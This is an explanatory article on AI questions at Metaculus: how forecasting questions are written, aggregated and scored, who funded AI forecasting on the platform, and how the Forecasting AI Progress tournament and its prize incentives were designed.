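# AI on Metaculus: question series, tournaments and the funders behind them

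## What is Metaculus, and how does a question about AI become a forecast?

Metaculus is a public website where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Its questions cover subjects such as elections, epidemics and wars, and artificial intelligence is one of the largest. By October 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive, according to Metaculus. Since 2019, foundations, research groups and policy organisations have paid the platform, or worked with it, to ask questions about AI. Metaculus names the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin as its creators. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety. Metaculus is now a public benefit corporation, a type of US company with a social purpose in its charter.

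Anyone can sign up and forecast. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* compares its volunteers to Wikipedia editors and says they are motivated by yearly accuracy leaderboards, medals, cash prizes and, most of all, the wish to be right. Metaculus also pays a smaller group of Pro Forecasters, recruited mostly from members with the best track records, to provide forecasts and written reasons for particular projects. Automated forecasting programs take part too, but by default the site excludes them from the crowd's forecast.

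Metaculus resembles a betting market, except that forecasters don't stake money. On Polymarket or Kalshi, a trader who thinks an event is 70% likely has reason to buy shares in it while they cost less than 70 cents on the dollar, and the price serves as the market's probability. A forecaster on Metaculus enters 70%, and the site combines the entries by formula. Wealth therefore gives a forecaster no extra influence, and nobody has to tie up money to forecast a question about 2040. However, a careless forecaster loses only points or a chance at a prize.

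### From a concern to a written question

Nobody can forecast "Will AI systems soon be competent assistants?" as worded, because two honest people could watch the same events and disagree about the answer. Forecasters address this through operationalization, which means turning a vague concern into a question that a named source can settle. *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024) covers one measurable part of the concern. GAIA is a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and its tasks require an AI assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. People can look up the best score at the end of a year, though it covers much less than the original concern.

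Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give question writers a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. One example that fails is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, because there is no agreed way to tell one type of AI goal from another. In such cases, Metaculus advises writers to ask several narrow questions around the theme.

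A question's resolution criteria are the written rules that settle its answer, and Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. They define the terms, name a source, fix the dates and provide for odd cases, such as a source that stops publishing. Metaculus also has its moderators check whether the question's author cares about one source's figure or the underlying fact. If it is the underlying fact, the criteria should list fallback sources.

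AI scores put a heavy load on this wording. Metaculus asked for the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on August 31, 2026, and 109 people had answered by June. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models, and its index is a weighted blend of many test results. In its current method, for instance, Artificial Analysis gives a 1,000-question exam named HLE-Diamond a weight of 10%. The company revises the blend often:

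- On June 16, with the question already open, Artificial Analysis (2026) brought out a new version. The top model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 but was unavailable to users at the time, and the best available model scored 56. Criteria have to state whether an unavailable model counts.
- On August 6 Artificial Analysis had Claude Opus 5 in first place with 63.
- On September 4, four days after the question's date, Artificial Analysis swapped some of the tests for harder ones. One version later, Artificial Analysis gave the same Claude Opus 5 a score of 51, and the leading models 53.

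An administrator who read the top score off the website a few weeks late would have recorded a drop of ten points, although no model had become worse. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, another forecasting platform, used the same index for a question on OpenAI's best model at the end of 2025. Its criteria called for the final value published on the day and excluded any score that Artificial Analysis had labelled an estimate. When that question opened, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70, while the much stronger Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August 2026, so a score on such an index means little unless the version is given.

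### Opening, forecasting and resolution

Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question once it opens, because people have already made forecasts based on the original wording. The site initially hides the crowd's forecast so that the earliest predictions do not influence later ones. It hid this figure for three days on the GAIA question, which opened on March 24, 2024.

On a yes/no question, which Metaculus calls binary, a forecaster enters a single probability. One example is whether any AI system will beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030, which the crowd put at 98% in June 2026. On a numeric question, the forecaster uses sliders to shape a probability curve over the possible values, making it higher where the answer seems more likely. The site then shows the median and the range that holds the middle half of the probability. For the highest score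 before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test built on visual puzzles, the crowd's median in October 2026 was 96.5, and the middle half ran from 94.4 to 98.3.

Date questions work the same way, with dates instead of numbers. In October 2026 the crowd's median for the first general AI system was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036, a spread of more than eight years that the median alone doesn't show. Many numeric and date questions also have an open end, so forecasters can place probability beyond the range shown.

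Forecasters may revise their entries until the question closes. The GAIA question closed on December 31, 2024, with the crowd forecast at 65. On January 28, 2025, an administrator resolved it, or recorded the official answer, as 65.12. This close match is weak evidence of foresight because the 19 forecasters could keep updating until the last day, when most of the relevant news was already out. An earlier closing date makes the test harder. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) concerned the public leaderboard on August 31 but closed on August 1, so its 124 forecasters had to forecast at least a month ahead.

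Only Metaculus' administrators can resolve a question. If the facts remain unclear, they mark the question ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question's wording does not fit them, they annul it. Neither outcome counts towards anyone's score. In the 2026 group *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September*, three of the four linked questions resolved to values, and the administrators annulled the fourth, on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. Any accuracy figure for AI questions therefore covers only those that resolved with an answer.

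### How many forecasts become one

The Community Prediction, the platform's main aggregate, is a median of forecasters' current forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The site keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and weights the *n*th in proportion to e^√n. On a question with 100 forecasters, roughly ten new or revised forecasts are enough to move the result substantially. Without the weights, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% would have a median of 60%, even if the lowest dropped to 1%. If the person at 60% withdrew, the median would fall to 50%, halfway between the remaining two. Because old forecasts can mislead, the site by default withdraws any forecast that its owner has not renewed within a tenth of the question's lifetime.

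An older aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, gave more weight to people with good track records. Metaculus staff say it also pushed the result away from the middle to correct for systematic human biases. It was only slightly better than the Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, and Metaculus retired it in November 2024. Open Philanthropy, the US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, used it in a 2023 analysis of its AI tournament, taking the forecast at the time each question closed.

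### Keeping score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome of a yes/no question, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, while picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

Even an ideal forecaster gets a worse Brier score on hard questions. If events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance do happen 70% of the time, the average score on them is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, not far from the 0.25 of someone who answers 50% to every question. A Brier score near 0.25 can therefore come from poor forecasting or from questions whose odds were close to even.

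The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and a higher score is better. The same 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The log and Brier scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. A wrong forecast of 99% gets a log score of −4.6, and one of 99.9% gets −6.9. Their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.98 and just under 1.

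For numeric and date questions, the log score is the natural log of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true answer. A flat curve across the whole range has height 1, and ln 1 = 0, so a uniform guess scores 0. A forecaster who spreads all the probability evenly over one quarter of the range has a curve four times as high there, and scores ln 4, about 1.4, if the answer falls in that quarter. If it falls in another quarter, the score is about −4.6, the minimum Metaculus sets to prevent infinite losses.

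Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* demonstrates this with the Baseline score, a log score rescaled so that 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and enters 80% gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, for an expected score of +28. Entering 90% instead raises the possible gain to 85 points but the possible loss to 232, and the expected score drops to +21.

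Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, so a good forecast earns more if it is made early. If a question resolves before its closing date, the remaining days count as zero. Without that rule, people could game any question of the form "will this happen before 2030?", which can resolve early only as a yes, by entering a high probability at the start and lowering it towards the deadline. Metaculus ranks forecasters by Peer score, which is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100.

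### Tournaments, series, indexes and where questions come from

A tournament is a set of questions with a joint ranking and usually prize money. Since March 2024 Metaculus has added up each forecaster's Peer scores and divided the prize pool in proportion to the square of the total. If three people finish with totals of 300, 200 and 100, they receive $900, $400 and $100 from a $1,400 pool. Squaring favours people who forecast early and on every question. A question series also groups questions by subject, but it has no prize pool and awards no medals.

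An index on Metaculus combines several questions into one number that tracks a broad theme. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* is meant to track how prepared society would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived in 2030. At a workshop in November 2024, participants imagined asking an oracle three questions about the world just before AGI arrived, then cut the resulting list to eight. Each question has a weight, which can come from a formal measure of how informative the question is, but *Announcing Indexes*, which introduced the format, says weights may also be "vibes-based". Even if the forecasts are excellent, the index can therefore still reflect the taste of whoever picked and weighted the questions.

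A question can reach the site by three routes. Any logged-in user can propose one, as romeodean did with GAIA. Volunteer moderators elected by the community review the proposals, typically within a week or two, and Metaculus can edit them as it sees fit. Some calls for ideas offer a reward. For the 2026 forecasting contest that Metaculus runs with the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, the blog's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* promised the ten best contributors between $150 and $700.

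Metaculus' own staff write many of the other questions. The rest begin with a sponsor (a foundation, agency or company) that pays for forecasts on a subject. Metaculus and the sponsor then decide which uncertainties to turn into new questions and which existing questions are already relevant. The routes can overlap, since a sponsor may fund a tournament and leave staff to write the questions. Pro Forecasters also work on private question sets for clients, so the public site includes only part of what sponsors have commissioned.

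## How did AI become one of Metaculus's largest subjects, and who paid for it?

In early 2019 Metaculus had about 10,000 registered users, more than 1,000 questions and nobody working on it full time, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *April 2019* (2019). The fund supports work on humanity's long-term prospects, much of it AI safety research. Anthony Aguirre had asked it for $150,000 to expand Metaculus and got $70,000. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, worried that Metaculus would struggle without a full-time leader and that the rival Good Judgment Project had far more people and money. But he praised the team for helping researchers who study threats to human survival, such as two people it was helping to set up a private version of the site focused on AI.

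Funding specifically for AI questions followed in July 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus a $100,000 contract for work on forecasting the future of machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Carl Shulman, an external investigator, recommended the contract. External investigators are not full-time staff, and Open Philanthropy forbids them to recommend money for organisations they are affiliated with. The contract appears in Open Philanthropy's later grant lists as "AI Forecasting Tournament", after the contest it led to, Forecasting AI Progress.

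A parallel contract for $121,124 went to the forecasting company Hypermind to collaborate with Metaculus on the tournament. Open Philanthropy named four themes for the forecasts: hardware and supercomputing, performance and benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact. The investigator this time was Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance team. The two contracts totaled $221,124.

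Metaculus meanwhile continued to rely on small grants. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), Habryka recommended another $65,000. Metaculus now had a full-time leader, Tamay Besiroglu, and Habryka thought its question writers were much better than Good Judgment's at producing forecasts that mattered to people working on global catastrophic risks.

In 2021 the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund made two grants to Metaculus. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) explains that the larger grant, of $234,543, would pay staff and support about ten tournaments, with possible subjects including AI, biosecurity, animal welfare, climate change and global poverty. The other, of $73,500, would pay a question author for a year and put $20,000 into prizes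 for tournaments and for Fortified Essays, essays built around forecasts from the platform. The fund hoped Metaculus would continue projects like Forecasting AI Progress. The circle of people involved was small. The fund manager who assessed both grants did not vote on them because of working with Metaculus on a tournament, and Open Philanthropy had awarded the fund itself $500,000.

### The 2022 grant and the AI team

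Open Philanthropy then recommended a $5.5 million grant to improve the platform and its services, nearly 18 times as much as the two 2021 grants combined. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) dates the award to May 2022. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy directed. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to give itself, its grantees and others better tools for planning, and named extreme risks from AI and from synthetic pathogens as areas where those tools would help.

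Metaculus began hiring. In July christian (2022), in *Metaculus is seeking experienced leaders, researchers & operators for high-impact roles*, advertised on its behalf for an AI Forecasting Lead to develop a comprehensive agenda for the subject. Nuño Sempere, who writes a newsletter on forecasting, put the staff at 12 in *Forecasting Newsletter September 2022* (2022) and presumed that the Open Philanthropy grant was paying for the new AI team. On October 18 christian (2022), in *Metaculus is building a team dedicated to AI forecasting*, listed three jobs:

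- A machine learning engineer would keep the team's AI data up to date and use models to forecast an "enormous set of questions" about the course of AI.
- A research analyst would write questions, run tournaments and coordinate Pro Forecasters, and share what came out with researchers and decision makers.
- A quantitative research analyst would model AI progress and its effects, so that people could test ideas about what drives it.

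Only the research analyst's job centred on crowd forecasting. The other two people would mostly build models, so Metaculus was no longer relying only on its volunteers for answers about AI. According to Metaculus' *Research Analyst AI Forecasting*, the analyst would write some reports for the public and confidential ones for influential organisations.

Metaculus's chief executive, Gaia Dempsey, reported in *Metaculus Year in Review 2022* that by the end of the year Metaculus had doubled its staff and built new teams for AI, leadership, engineering and design. AI was the only subject with a new team of its own. Metaculus also launched 13 tournaments that year with $77,500 in prizes, but Dempsey described their core themes as public health, biosecurity and nuclear risk. So the $5.5 million probably helped to pay for AI work, but unlike the 2019 contract, it wasn't specifically for AI.

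In *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022*, Sempere wrote that he could see Metaculus's money going into more hiring, new teams and more contests. He contrasted this with INFER, a forecasting platform whose parent organisation had received about $8 million from Open Philanthropy and had much less to show in public. This is an outsider's impression of activity, and it doesn't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

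### Forecasting Our World in Data and the collapse of FTX

One of the 13 tournaments, Forecasting Our World in Data, had a different backer. The Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave Metaculus a grant for it. Our World in Data is a website that publishes charts of long-run trends, from child mortality to energy use. Forecasters predicted 30 of its measures at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years from 2022.

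Three of the 30 measures concerned AI or computing: the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system, annual investment in AI companies, and the speed of the fastest supercomputer. The rest ranged from carbon emissions to the number of chickens slaughtered for meat. Metaculus' final report, *Forecasting Our World in Data*, explains that the platform, the website and the funders chose the measures together, partly for their relevance to effective altruism and to research on the long-term future.

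Nearly 20 Pro Forecasters made predictions on 20 of the 30 measures, including all three on AI and computing, with at least 10 of them on each question. The public tournament covered all 30 measures and was open to a community of more than 2,000, but questions drew an average of only 19 people. Metaculus offered $8,000 for accuracy on the one-year questions and another $8,000 for accuracy on the three-year ones. Because the longest questions would not resolve until 2122, it used the remaining $4,000 to reward good written comments, rather than accuracy, on the 10-, 30- and 100-year questions.

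Metaculus opened the questions in three batches, on October 12, 19 and 26, 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. A reader asked whether Metaculus would still pay the prizes if FTX's creditors recovered the grant, and Metaculus replied that it would make sure the winners got them. Metaculus also finished the work and published the report on February 1, 2023.

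The Future Fund had also been running its own contest, with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its assumptions about the future of AI. After the bankruptcy, Nick Beckstead, who had announced the contest, wrote that the fund was now very unlikely to pay. Metaculus kept its own project going because it had already set it up and was willing to guarantee the prizes. But the loss of a second large funder of AI forecasting left Metaculus more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

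### Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme

In April 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3 million for the platform. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* (2023) describes the aim as making forecasts more accurate and better calibrated in fields such as AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

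At that point Open Philanthropy had no separate forecasting programme, and Muehlhauser's AI governance team handled these grants. On February 19, 2024, Tereick (2024) announced in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* that forecasting had become an official focus area. It had two full-time staff, Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto, who moved over from the AI governance team. They wanted to fund accurate forecasts on questions that could change decision makers' choices, and to get more decision makers to use forecasts. Their remit covered global health as well as catastrophic risks. Tereick said he was uncertain which type of project was most promising.

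Many readers doubted that forecasting deserved charitable money at all. One commenter, whose reply to Tereick was among the most popular, suspected that forecasting appealed to effective altruists because they like games, and had yet to see a robust case for funding it. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, thought that Metaculus and INFER looked "underwhelming on publicly observable impact per dollar", judging by their usefulness to important decision makers, their activity and the quality of forecasters' written reasons. Private influence might make up for this, but Lifland was sceptical. Lifland found possible forecasting grants most appealing when they were closely related to AI.

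Habryka answered that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive had probably moved more charitable money than any other research in recent years. Such forecasts also come from individual researchers and surveys, so this argument supports AI forecasting in general more than it supports any particular platform.

Two months after the announcement, the new programme gave Metaculus $2.75 million. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) justified the grant in almost the same words used for the 2023 grant, again naming AI and biosecurity. In May 2024 Metaculus received another $532,400, this time from the budget for AI risk. Open Philanthropy had called for proposals to test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, and Metaculus proposed a series of tournaments comparing language models with human forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's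 Pro Forecasters were still beating individual bots in May 2026.

The forecasting programme lasted about two years. In its last call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, offered to fund AI tools that forecast or help people reason. It planned to spend $8 million to $10 million and expected AI forecasters to match or beat the best humans soon, which would make forecasts much cheaper. On February 25, 2026, it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It told applicants in its *Request for Proposals* that it would still assess their submissions but would probably fund fewer projects than planned.

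The fund has been inactive since March 30, 2026. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. This puts some forecasting back under AI, where it was before 2024. A proposal to forecast AI progress fits easily there, but general support for a platform that also covers elections and epidemics may be harder to get.

### How much of the money was for AI?

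Open Philanthropy listed five awards to Metaculus, which served three different purposes.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Type of support |
|---|---:|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | Forecasting the future of machine learning | Questions about AI |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Improving the platform and services, with extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens among the reasons | General |
| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Improving the platform, with AI and biosecurity among the reasons | General |
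| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Improving the platform, with AI and biosecurity among the reasons | General |
| May 2024 | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with humans | Tests of AI systems as forecasters |

Together the awards total $11,882,400, and 95% of that is general support. The only award specifically for questions about AI is the 2019 contract, which is less than 1% of the total. Adding Hypermind's contract would slightly more than double the amount for AI questions. The tournaments for language models are also AI work, but they test how well AI systems forecast, and their questions can be about anything.

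AI funding was more than the $100,000 but less than the full $11.9 million. General support pays for the website, scoring and staff that every AI question depends on, and in 2022 Metaculus used its larger budget to build an AI team. The awards don't divide the platform money by subject, so AI's share of it is unknown.

Open Philanthropy's award categories are a poor guide to its funding of AI questions on Metaculus. The 2019 contract was the only contract that paid for questions about AI. Open Philanthropy described it as part of its work on AI risk but lists it under Forecasting. Of the five awards, only the $532,400 for testing language models is listed under AI risk.

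The list may also be incomplete, so the total is best read as a minimum. Open Philanthropy usually publishes no page for work it pays for under a contractor agreement, though it made an exception for the 2019 contracts. Daniel and colleagues, for instance, mentioned a series on animal welfare that Metaculus ran with Open Philanthropy and that is not named in any of the five awards.

### AI's share of the question series

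AI's place on the site is easier to measure. In mid-2026 Metaculus listed 41 question series, and the counts beside them add up to 1,270. Six of the series each cover one side of AI:

| Series | Questions |
|---|---:|
| AI Demonstrations | 71 |
| Business of AI | 63 |
| AI Technical Benchmarks | 62 |
| AI Safety | 48 |
| AI in China | 39 |
| AI Training and Compute | 22 |
| **Total** | **305** |

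Seven smaller series, on subjects such as robotics, AI risk and life after general AI arrives, add 97 entries, bringing AI to 402 entries in 13 series, or 32% of the total. The largest series overall is the Metaculus Learning Academy, a training collection with 182 questions. Without it, AI's share rises to 37%. No other subject has nearly as many entries. Animal welfare has one series of 77 questions, and the largest series on nuclear risk has 62.

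These figures count entries, and a question can belong to several series. A question about a Chinese company's test score could count three times, under China, business and benchmarks. The 13 series therefore probably contain fewer than 402 different AI questions. The overlap also affects the total of 1,270, so the true share could be higher or lower than 32%. The list leaves out tournaments and questions that belong to no series, and it doesn't show how many people forecast on each question.

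None of the six main series has a sponsor in its title, but some of the smaller ones name an outside partner, such as the research group Epoch AI or the journalist Timothy B. Lee. This is consistent with the grants, since most of the grant money supported the platform as a whole. The titles are weak evidence, though, because a sponsor can pay for questions without putting its name on the series.

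## How was the Forecasting AI Progress tournament designed?

Open Philanthropy's 2019 contract with Metaculus led to Forecasting AI Progress, a public tournament with $50,000 in prizes. It officially ran from December 9, 2020 to May 1, 2023, but entrants made their prize forecasts in about the first four months, and the remaining time was mostly spent waiting for questions to resolve. The announcement, *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*, described it as a proof of concept. The organisers wanted to collect a very large set of AI forecasts over different lengths of time, use them to find better ways of combining forecasts, and then build a "map" of the future of AI.

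### The forerunner of 2019 and 2020

Metaculus had already tried AI questions on a smaller group. In August 2019, Metaculus announced in *Introducing the domain system* that the site could now split off subdomains, sections with their own questions and users. Its *Discussion* of the new system suggested using a subdomain to cover one issue in much more detail, with the headline questions on the main site and the technical ones on the subdomain.

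In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a series of AI questions without publishing them on the main site. Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy later reviewed the results in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). According to Prieto, the forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. By then, 34 of the questions had resolved, 23 of them yes/no questions and 11 with a range of possible answers.

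The AI subdomain attracted few forecasters. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found that a quarter of the way through a question's life, the median AI question had 12 predictions on the subdomain and 39 on the main site. Many of the subdomain's questions were also overdue to be resolved. A person who had written many of them told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 within weeks, but 18 months later he had not. The tournament that followed was open to everyone, and its prizes gave Metaculus a strong reason to resolve at least the questions that counted toward them.

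### Three rounds and four kinds of question

The tournament had three rounds, all named after ideas in machine learning. The questions covered the state of AI six months ahead in the Maximum Likelihood round, 12 months ahead in the Hill Climbing round, and 24 months ahead in the Deep Learning round. Each round had about 30 of these questions, plus some about much later dates. Prieto counted 111 questions altogether.

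Entrants had two months to forecast in each round, and the rounds overlapped. The first opened in mid-December 2020, the second in mid-January 2021 and the third in mid-February. Entrants could revise their forecasts until a round closed, so for a "six-month" forecast they often had to predict only four months ahead.

The questions fell into four groups, which match the themes that Open Philanthropy had named when it hired Hypermind to work on the tournament:

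- Benchmark questions asked how well the best AI system would do on a standard test. One asked for the top accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, on June 14, 2021. Accuracy here meant the share of photographs for which a system's first guess was right.
- Questions on computing power included Metaculus' *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)*, on the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The answer for June 2021 was 2.8 exaFLOPS, or 2.8 billion billion calculations per second.
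- Some questions asked for a count of research papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. One was on few-shot learning, in which an AI system learns a task from only a handful of examples.
- Economic questions used figures such as Alphabet's stock market value on February 14, 2023.

Of the 69 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023, 32 were about benchmarks, 17 about paper counts, 10 about computing power and 10 about the economy.

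For the few-shot question, entrants estimated how many papers would appear between December 14, 2020 and June 14, 2021, on a scale from 450 to 1,200. Metaculus (2020) recorded forecasts from 74 people. Their combined median was 749, and the answer was 744. The middle half of the combined probability ran from 666 to 849.

Later rounds repeated many of the same measures over longer periods, which was a sensible way to test how accuracy changes with the length of the forecast, since the subject stayed the same. But people lost interest as the tournament went on. The one-year version of the few-shot question had 36 forecasters and the two-year version 31, fewer than half the original number. Any comparison of six-month and two-year accuracy therefore also compares a larger crowd with a smaller one.

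Sempere (2021) reported in *Forecasting Newsletter* that when the first round opened, some people on the tournament's discussion page complained that the questions were neither informative nor intellectually stimulating. Prieto had more specific doubts about whether the questions measured anything important about AI. The supercomputers on the top-500 list mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest don't have the graphics chips used for AI. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. These measures were easy to look up, which made them good for scoring forecasters, but someone could forecast them perfectly and still have a poor idea of what AI would be able to do.

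### The advisory board

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists six advisers. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage were on OpenAI's policy team, and Carroll "Max" Wainwright was a safety researcher at OpenAI who had co-founded Metaculus. The other three were Joscha Bach of the AI Foundation, Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Saurabh Mishra, who managed Stanford University's AI Index, which tracks the field with data.

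The board had plenty of relevant knowledge, but half of its members came from OpenAI, which had a direct influence on some of the answers. For example, forecasters were asked to predict the largest amount of computation ever used to train an AI system, and OpenAI was one of the few companies that might set that record. This is a possible conflict of interest but not evidence of bias, because an advisory title doesn't show that someone chose or worded any question.

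### Prizes and rules

Five prizes made up the $50,000. Each went to the top five people in its category, with these payouts by rank:

| Prize | Awarded for | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum Likelihood | First round | $2,200 | $1,500 | $1,300 | $1,100 | $900 | $7,000 |
| Hill Climbing | Second round | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,750 | $1,250 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
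| Deep Learning | Third round | $2,500 | $1,750 | $1,300 | $1,050 | $900 | $7,500 |
| Bayes | All three rounds together | $7,500 | $5,000 | $3,500 | $2,500 | $1,500 | $20,000 |
| Dreyfus | Essays on the long-term future of AI | $2,250 | $1,750 | $1,250 | $750 | $500 | $6,500 |

Forecasters competed for $43,500, and someone who came first in everything would have won $15,200 of it. The Dreyfus Prize was a separate prize for essays, and people could enter without making any forecasts.

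Entrants had to forecast every question in a round to qualify for its prize, and every question in the tournament to qualify for the Bayes Prize. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* instructions, the organisers wanted forecasts over many time horizons so they could compare accuracy across them. The rule also prevented entrants from improving their results by skipping difficult questions.

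Most players didn't reach the maximum number of questions. Metaculus's *Contests* leaderboard for the second round lists 20 of 94 players with 24 questions, the most anyone had. Another ten had 23, and many had only one. The third-round leaderboard lists 25 of 76 players with the maximum of 26. So only about 20 to 25 people in each of these rounds were serious contenders for the five paid places.

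Metaculus also banned entrants from forecasting the same questions on Hypermind, which ran them in parallel. In the second and third rounds, entrants had to write at least three comments to qualify for that round's prize. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) says Metaculus introduced this requirement after a disappointing first round, and attributes the disappointment to a lack of forecasts. But 74 people had answered the few-shot question, so the round may have lacked written reasoning more than forecasts.

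Entrants had a good reason not to post useful comments, because the prize money was fixed and helping rivals win more of it left less for the commenter. Sempere and Lawsen heard from one of the site's ten best forecasters, who had started commenting less for this reason, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. The three-comment rule only partly solved the problem, because entrants could follow it and still withhold their best information.

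### How top-five prizes can reward exaggeration

The tournament's points rewarded honest forecasts, but the prize money depended on rank. Only the top five won any, so someone who narrowly missed fifth place won nothing, just like someone who finished last. This gave forecasters who cared about money a reason to take risks.

Suppose 20 equally good forecasters compete for the $7,000 Maximum Likelihood Prize on a single yes/no question, and all of them believe the event is 60% likely. If they all forecast 60%, they tie, and an equal split gives each of them $350.

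Now suppose one of them enters 80% instead. If the event happens, which has a 60% chance, this person alone comes first and wins $2,200. If it doesn't, they come last and win nothing. Their expected winnings are 0.6 × $2,200 = $1,320, almost four times as much as before. The prize therefore rewards them for entering a probability they don't believe, even though doing so worsens their expected log score from −0.67 to −0.78.

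Real rounds had many more questions, and luck tends to even out as the number grows. Sempere and Lawsen ran computer simulations to see how much of the problem remained. In one, a forecaster who knew the exact odds competed with 30 others on five numeric questions, and the top three won prizes. When this forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting the forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions or more, distorting just one helped much less.

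Another of their simulations was closer to the real tournament, with 100 players, 30 questions and prizes for the top five. One player always entered the true probability curve. Ten others were skilled but slightly off target, and each overstated their confidence on five questions by making their curves half as wide as they should have been. Each of these ten had about a 15% chance of reaching the top five, compared with about 10% for the player who entered the true curve.

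This is strong evidence that the best forecaster can lose to people who take more risks. It is weaker evidence about deliberate exaggeration, since some unskilled players who never narrowed their curves also did better than the perfect forecaster. They occasionally scored very high just by being wrong in an unusual direction. The results also depend on the mix of players that Sempere and Lawsen invented.

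The results were close enough for one bold forecast to matter. In the second round, fifth place finished 18 points ahead of sixth (590 to 572), with $1,000 at stake if both qualified. In the third round, the gap was 23 points. One player in that round earned 216 points from a single question, so one lucky answer could be worth far more than the gap between winning a prize and missing out.

The Bayes Prize gave forecasters a reason not to exaggerate. It used the same forecasts to rank them over many more questions, and it offered more money, so an exaggeration that might help someone win one round could hurt them in the overall ranking. However, it also paid only the top five, and a forecaster with little hope of winning it could still gamble on a single round.

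None of this shows that anyone gave a dishonest forecast. A month before the tournament opened, Sempere (2020) had warned about prizes for the top few places in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, so the organisers could have known about the risk. If people exaggerated, the damage to the crowd's median was probably limited, since one extreme forecast can't move a median far. Exaggeration would have done more harm to the plan to learn from individual forecasts how best to combine them, because those forecasts would no longer have shown what people believed.

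Sempere and Lawsen suggest one solution, a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. Every improvement then raises a forecaster's chance of winning, and rewards don't drop suddenly after fifth place. The squared payouts that Metaculus adopted in 2024 also avoid that drop, but they still encourage some risk-taking, because doubling a score roughly quadruples the payment.

### The long-range questions

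Out-of-sample questions, which would resolve only after Metaculus had paid the prizes, did not affect entrants' scores or ranks in the tournament. Metaculus still told entrants that these "might be the most important to answer" for understanding the future of AI. Entrants had to answer them to qualify for a prize, but careless answers met this requirement too. Time spent thinking about 2030 also left less time for questions that could win money.

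Some people probably tried hard anyway. Metaculus promised to track everyone's performance and said the Dreyfus Prize essays would draw on these forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters can spend long hours on a platform, mostly unpaid, because they care about their scores. But caring about points doesn't always lead to careful work. Lawsen or Sempere, one of whom was among the site's top 50 forecasters, estimated that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the crowd.

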